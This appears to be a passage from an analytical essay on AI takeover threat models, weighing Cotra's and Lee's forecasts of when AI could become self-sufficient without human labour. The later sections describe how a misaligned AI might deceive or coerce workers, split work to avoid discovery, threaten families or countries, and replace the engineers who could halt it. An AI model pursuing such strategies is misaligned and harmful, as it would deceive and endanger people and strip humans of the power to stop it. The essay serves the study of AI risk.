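A population that relied only on existing machines wouldn't meet this definition for long. At first, the AIs could make their software more efficient and run more copies on the same chips. They would eventually run out of these improvements and have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power plants. They would also have to cope with pollution and solar storms.

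Cotra's milestone depends on how people use AI as well as how capable it is. If an AI could run a power plant but people still did all the repairs, she expects it would struggle to build robots quickly enough to keep the grid working after people died, though it might find another solution. She expects companies to automate quickly, because chip and equipment makers could then expand faster and more cheaply. She thinks regulation, habit and physical obstacles are unlikely to delay this by more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough.

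In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation for any industry. It reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. No major industry has reached adequacy yet. Cotra expects AI research to reach it within a couple of years, and thinks the resulting AIs could learn physical jobs from far less data than today's systems need.

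Lee's median estimate is that AI will become self-sufficient in 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never will. In his debate with Cotra, he says that once someone has built a prototype robot with all the relevant abilities of a person, it will probably take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired ones.

Lee's first reason is repairs. He says an AI that needed only a thousand robots could manage even if they broke down every week, because it could constantly repair or replace them, but that this becomes much harder if it needs tens of millions. Suppose it needs 20 million working robots, roughly the low end of Cotra's guess for the number of people needed today. Factories would have to replace 4 million a year if each robot lasts five years, 20 million if it lasts one year, and about a billion if it lasts a week.

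Repairing the robots would require far fewer new ones than replacing them. If each robot works 12 hours a day and needs an elbow motor replaced every week, and the job takes another robot two hours, repairs take about 5% of the robots' working time, counting both the robot being repaired and the one repairing it. But 20 million robots would still need 20 million new motors every week. Russian airlines had the same problem when they had plenty of mechanics and idle planes but too few engines.

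Lee's second reason is tacit knowledge, which comes up in the debate mainly in connection with chip factories. He also doubts that automating these factories would be as profitable as Cotra assumes, because most routine work there is probably automated already. The remaining workers fix machines, sometimes in the middle of the night, which takes very specific knowledge. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, so companies will have a strong reason to automate whatever limits TSMC's expansion.

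Faster learning would help an AI less in running a chip factory than in studying a textbook. A silicon wafer takes about three months to pass through a modern factory, so an AI that learned only from finished chips would get about four rounds of feedback a year. It could test individual production steps much sooner and run many experiments in parallel, but each test would use machine time that could otherwise produce chips.

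His third reason is that the necessary work is spread across the world. People have to climb telephone poles to replace cables, crawl under floors to connect others, and be at a mine in Chile if it supplies an essential material. A robot might do 99% of each job, but a person would have to be there for the rest.

Suppose robots do all but 1% of the work of 20 million people. The remaining hours would occupy 200,000 people full time. But if that work is spread across a million mines, substations and repair shops, and one person can look after two of them, the AI needs half a million people, most of whom have little to do on a normal day. These numbers are invented, but they show why better robots wouldn't reduce the number of people in proportion to the hours saved. A robot that could handle anything unexpected at one site would matter more than one that only saved hours.

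Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will do these scattered jobs. She compares them to language models. Engineers first automated arithmetic and chess with special-purpose programs, and then one kind of model learned to write code, write essays and hold conversations at about the same time. She expects robots to become capable of mining, construction and repairs together in a similar way. Lee instead expects companies to prefer cheaper specialised machines with a human helper.

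The comparison with language models fits robots' skills better than their hardware. A company can copy a finished model onto thousands of chips in a day, but each new mine needs its own robots, spare parts and charging points. How quickly improvements could spread therefore depends partly on whether software or hardware is holding robots back, which is disputed.

Part of Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on robots. A superintelligent AI might direct laboratory workers to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably find something eventually, but he thinks it could take decades. If Cotra is right about this route, the AI would need laboratories and a few skilled people, and its survival would hardly depend on today's factories and robots.

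### People under AI direction

An AI doesn't have to wait for robots if people will do the work. More than three billion people have jobs, and their hands are better than any robot's. Workers recover from small injuries and can learn to use new tools. They already live near the mines, power lines and factories where the work is.

Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society by directing people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra had proposed this as a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, and Lee accepts the basic idea but not her estimate of how few people it would take. It matters for existing hardware because an unskilled person following instructions can open a valve, change a tyre or load a truck without anyone redesigning the equipment.

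Forethought estimates very roughly that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. Phones or other sensors would let AI watch each worker and give advice in real time. AI would also plan whole factories and coordinate large projects.

| Source of the gain | Assumed increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
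| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top companies are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers switch to manual jobs |

These gains multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The second gain is the least certain, because top companies often have newer machines, better locations or first choice of workers, and advice from an AI wouldn't give those to everyone else. If good management explained only half of their threefold advantage on a logarithmic scale, it would raise output by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3), and the total would be about 7.

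Doubling the number of manual workers also helps only if they have equipment to use. In factories that run a single shift, the new workers could use the existing machines at night. This would increase output without new machines, but it would wear out the existing ones sooner. Chip factories and power stations already run around the clock, so they would gain much less from extra workers.

The tenfold figure is an upper range for a cooperative society. An AI would get less from unwilling workers, and how much less depends on whether it had their consent, deceived them or forced them.

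People would plausibly agree to work for the AI as long as it looked like an employer. Drivers for ride-hailing and delivery companies already take instructions from an app, and most never meet a manager. People might accept similar instructions from an AI that paid well, especially if it ran a company with human directors. Lee doubts that people would put up with this, but that doubt applies to people who know the AI is in charge.

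Deception lets an AI use people who would refuse if they knew whom they were working for. Most workers never see how their product is used, and someone who winds transformer coils does the same work for a hospital, a data centre or a rogue AI. A smaller number of people would see enough to become suspicious. If each independently has a 1% chance per year of working out the truth and telling someone, 100 such people give a 63% chance of discovery within a year, and 1,000 make it almost certain. The AI would therefore want to divide the work so that few people understood much of it.

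Coercion is the hardest approach to judge. The occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant suggests that soldiers can make engineers keep a plant safe but have trouble keeping enough of them. But Nazi Germany used coerced workers on a large scale. In August 1944, about 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war, most of them forced to work, made up roughly a quarter of its workforce. They produced a large share of Germany's weapons and food, although many worked slowly or sabotaged what they made.

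Germany could do this because guards, police and foremen watched the workers. An AI could do much of the watching through phones and cameras, but it would still need people or robots to carry out its threats. It could also threaten things outside the workplace, such as a worker's savings, reputation or family, or threaten a whole country, as in Shulman's scenario with a biological weapon.

### Ruling and surviving

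If an AI took over and people kept working, their repairs would keep the rate of machine losses low. The AI's control would depend mainly on how people behaved, and losing a few million robots wouldn't threaten it.

Seized machines would be harder to keep running without people. Russia's airliners have lasted for years, but they have depended on mechanics, smugglers and foreign factories. If everyone died, replacement parts would have to be made by machines that an AI controlled or be stripped from other planes. Chips would probably stop running long before they wore out, because most power stations would run short of fuel or shut down after an unrepaired fault. Solar panels and batteries could keep a few sites going for longer.

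An AI that ruled while people worked would also have reason to make itself less dependent on them. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain that supports AI, from mines to data centres, and to track how many people the chain needs each year. If it needed only a thousand, an AI could coerce them or find enough willing helpers, whereas a million workers across many countries could stop an AI by refusing to work, though only if they acted together.

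The people who are hardest to replace could have the most influence. If only a few thousand engineers know how to keep certain chip-making machines running, they could stop production within weeks by refusing to work. An AI would therefore have good reason to start by recording their work and training robots to do it. This might not look suspicious, because their employers would want the same for ordinary commercial reasons.

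Cotra expects a period in which nobody can be sure whether AI is self-sufficient. AIs would do most of the research and robots much of the physical work, while people still did odd jobs throughout the supply chain. A misaligned AI would face the same uncertainty. If it killed everyone and an essential repair then needed a person, it would eventually shut down too, so it might keep people alive for years after it could probably have managed without them.
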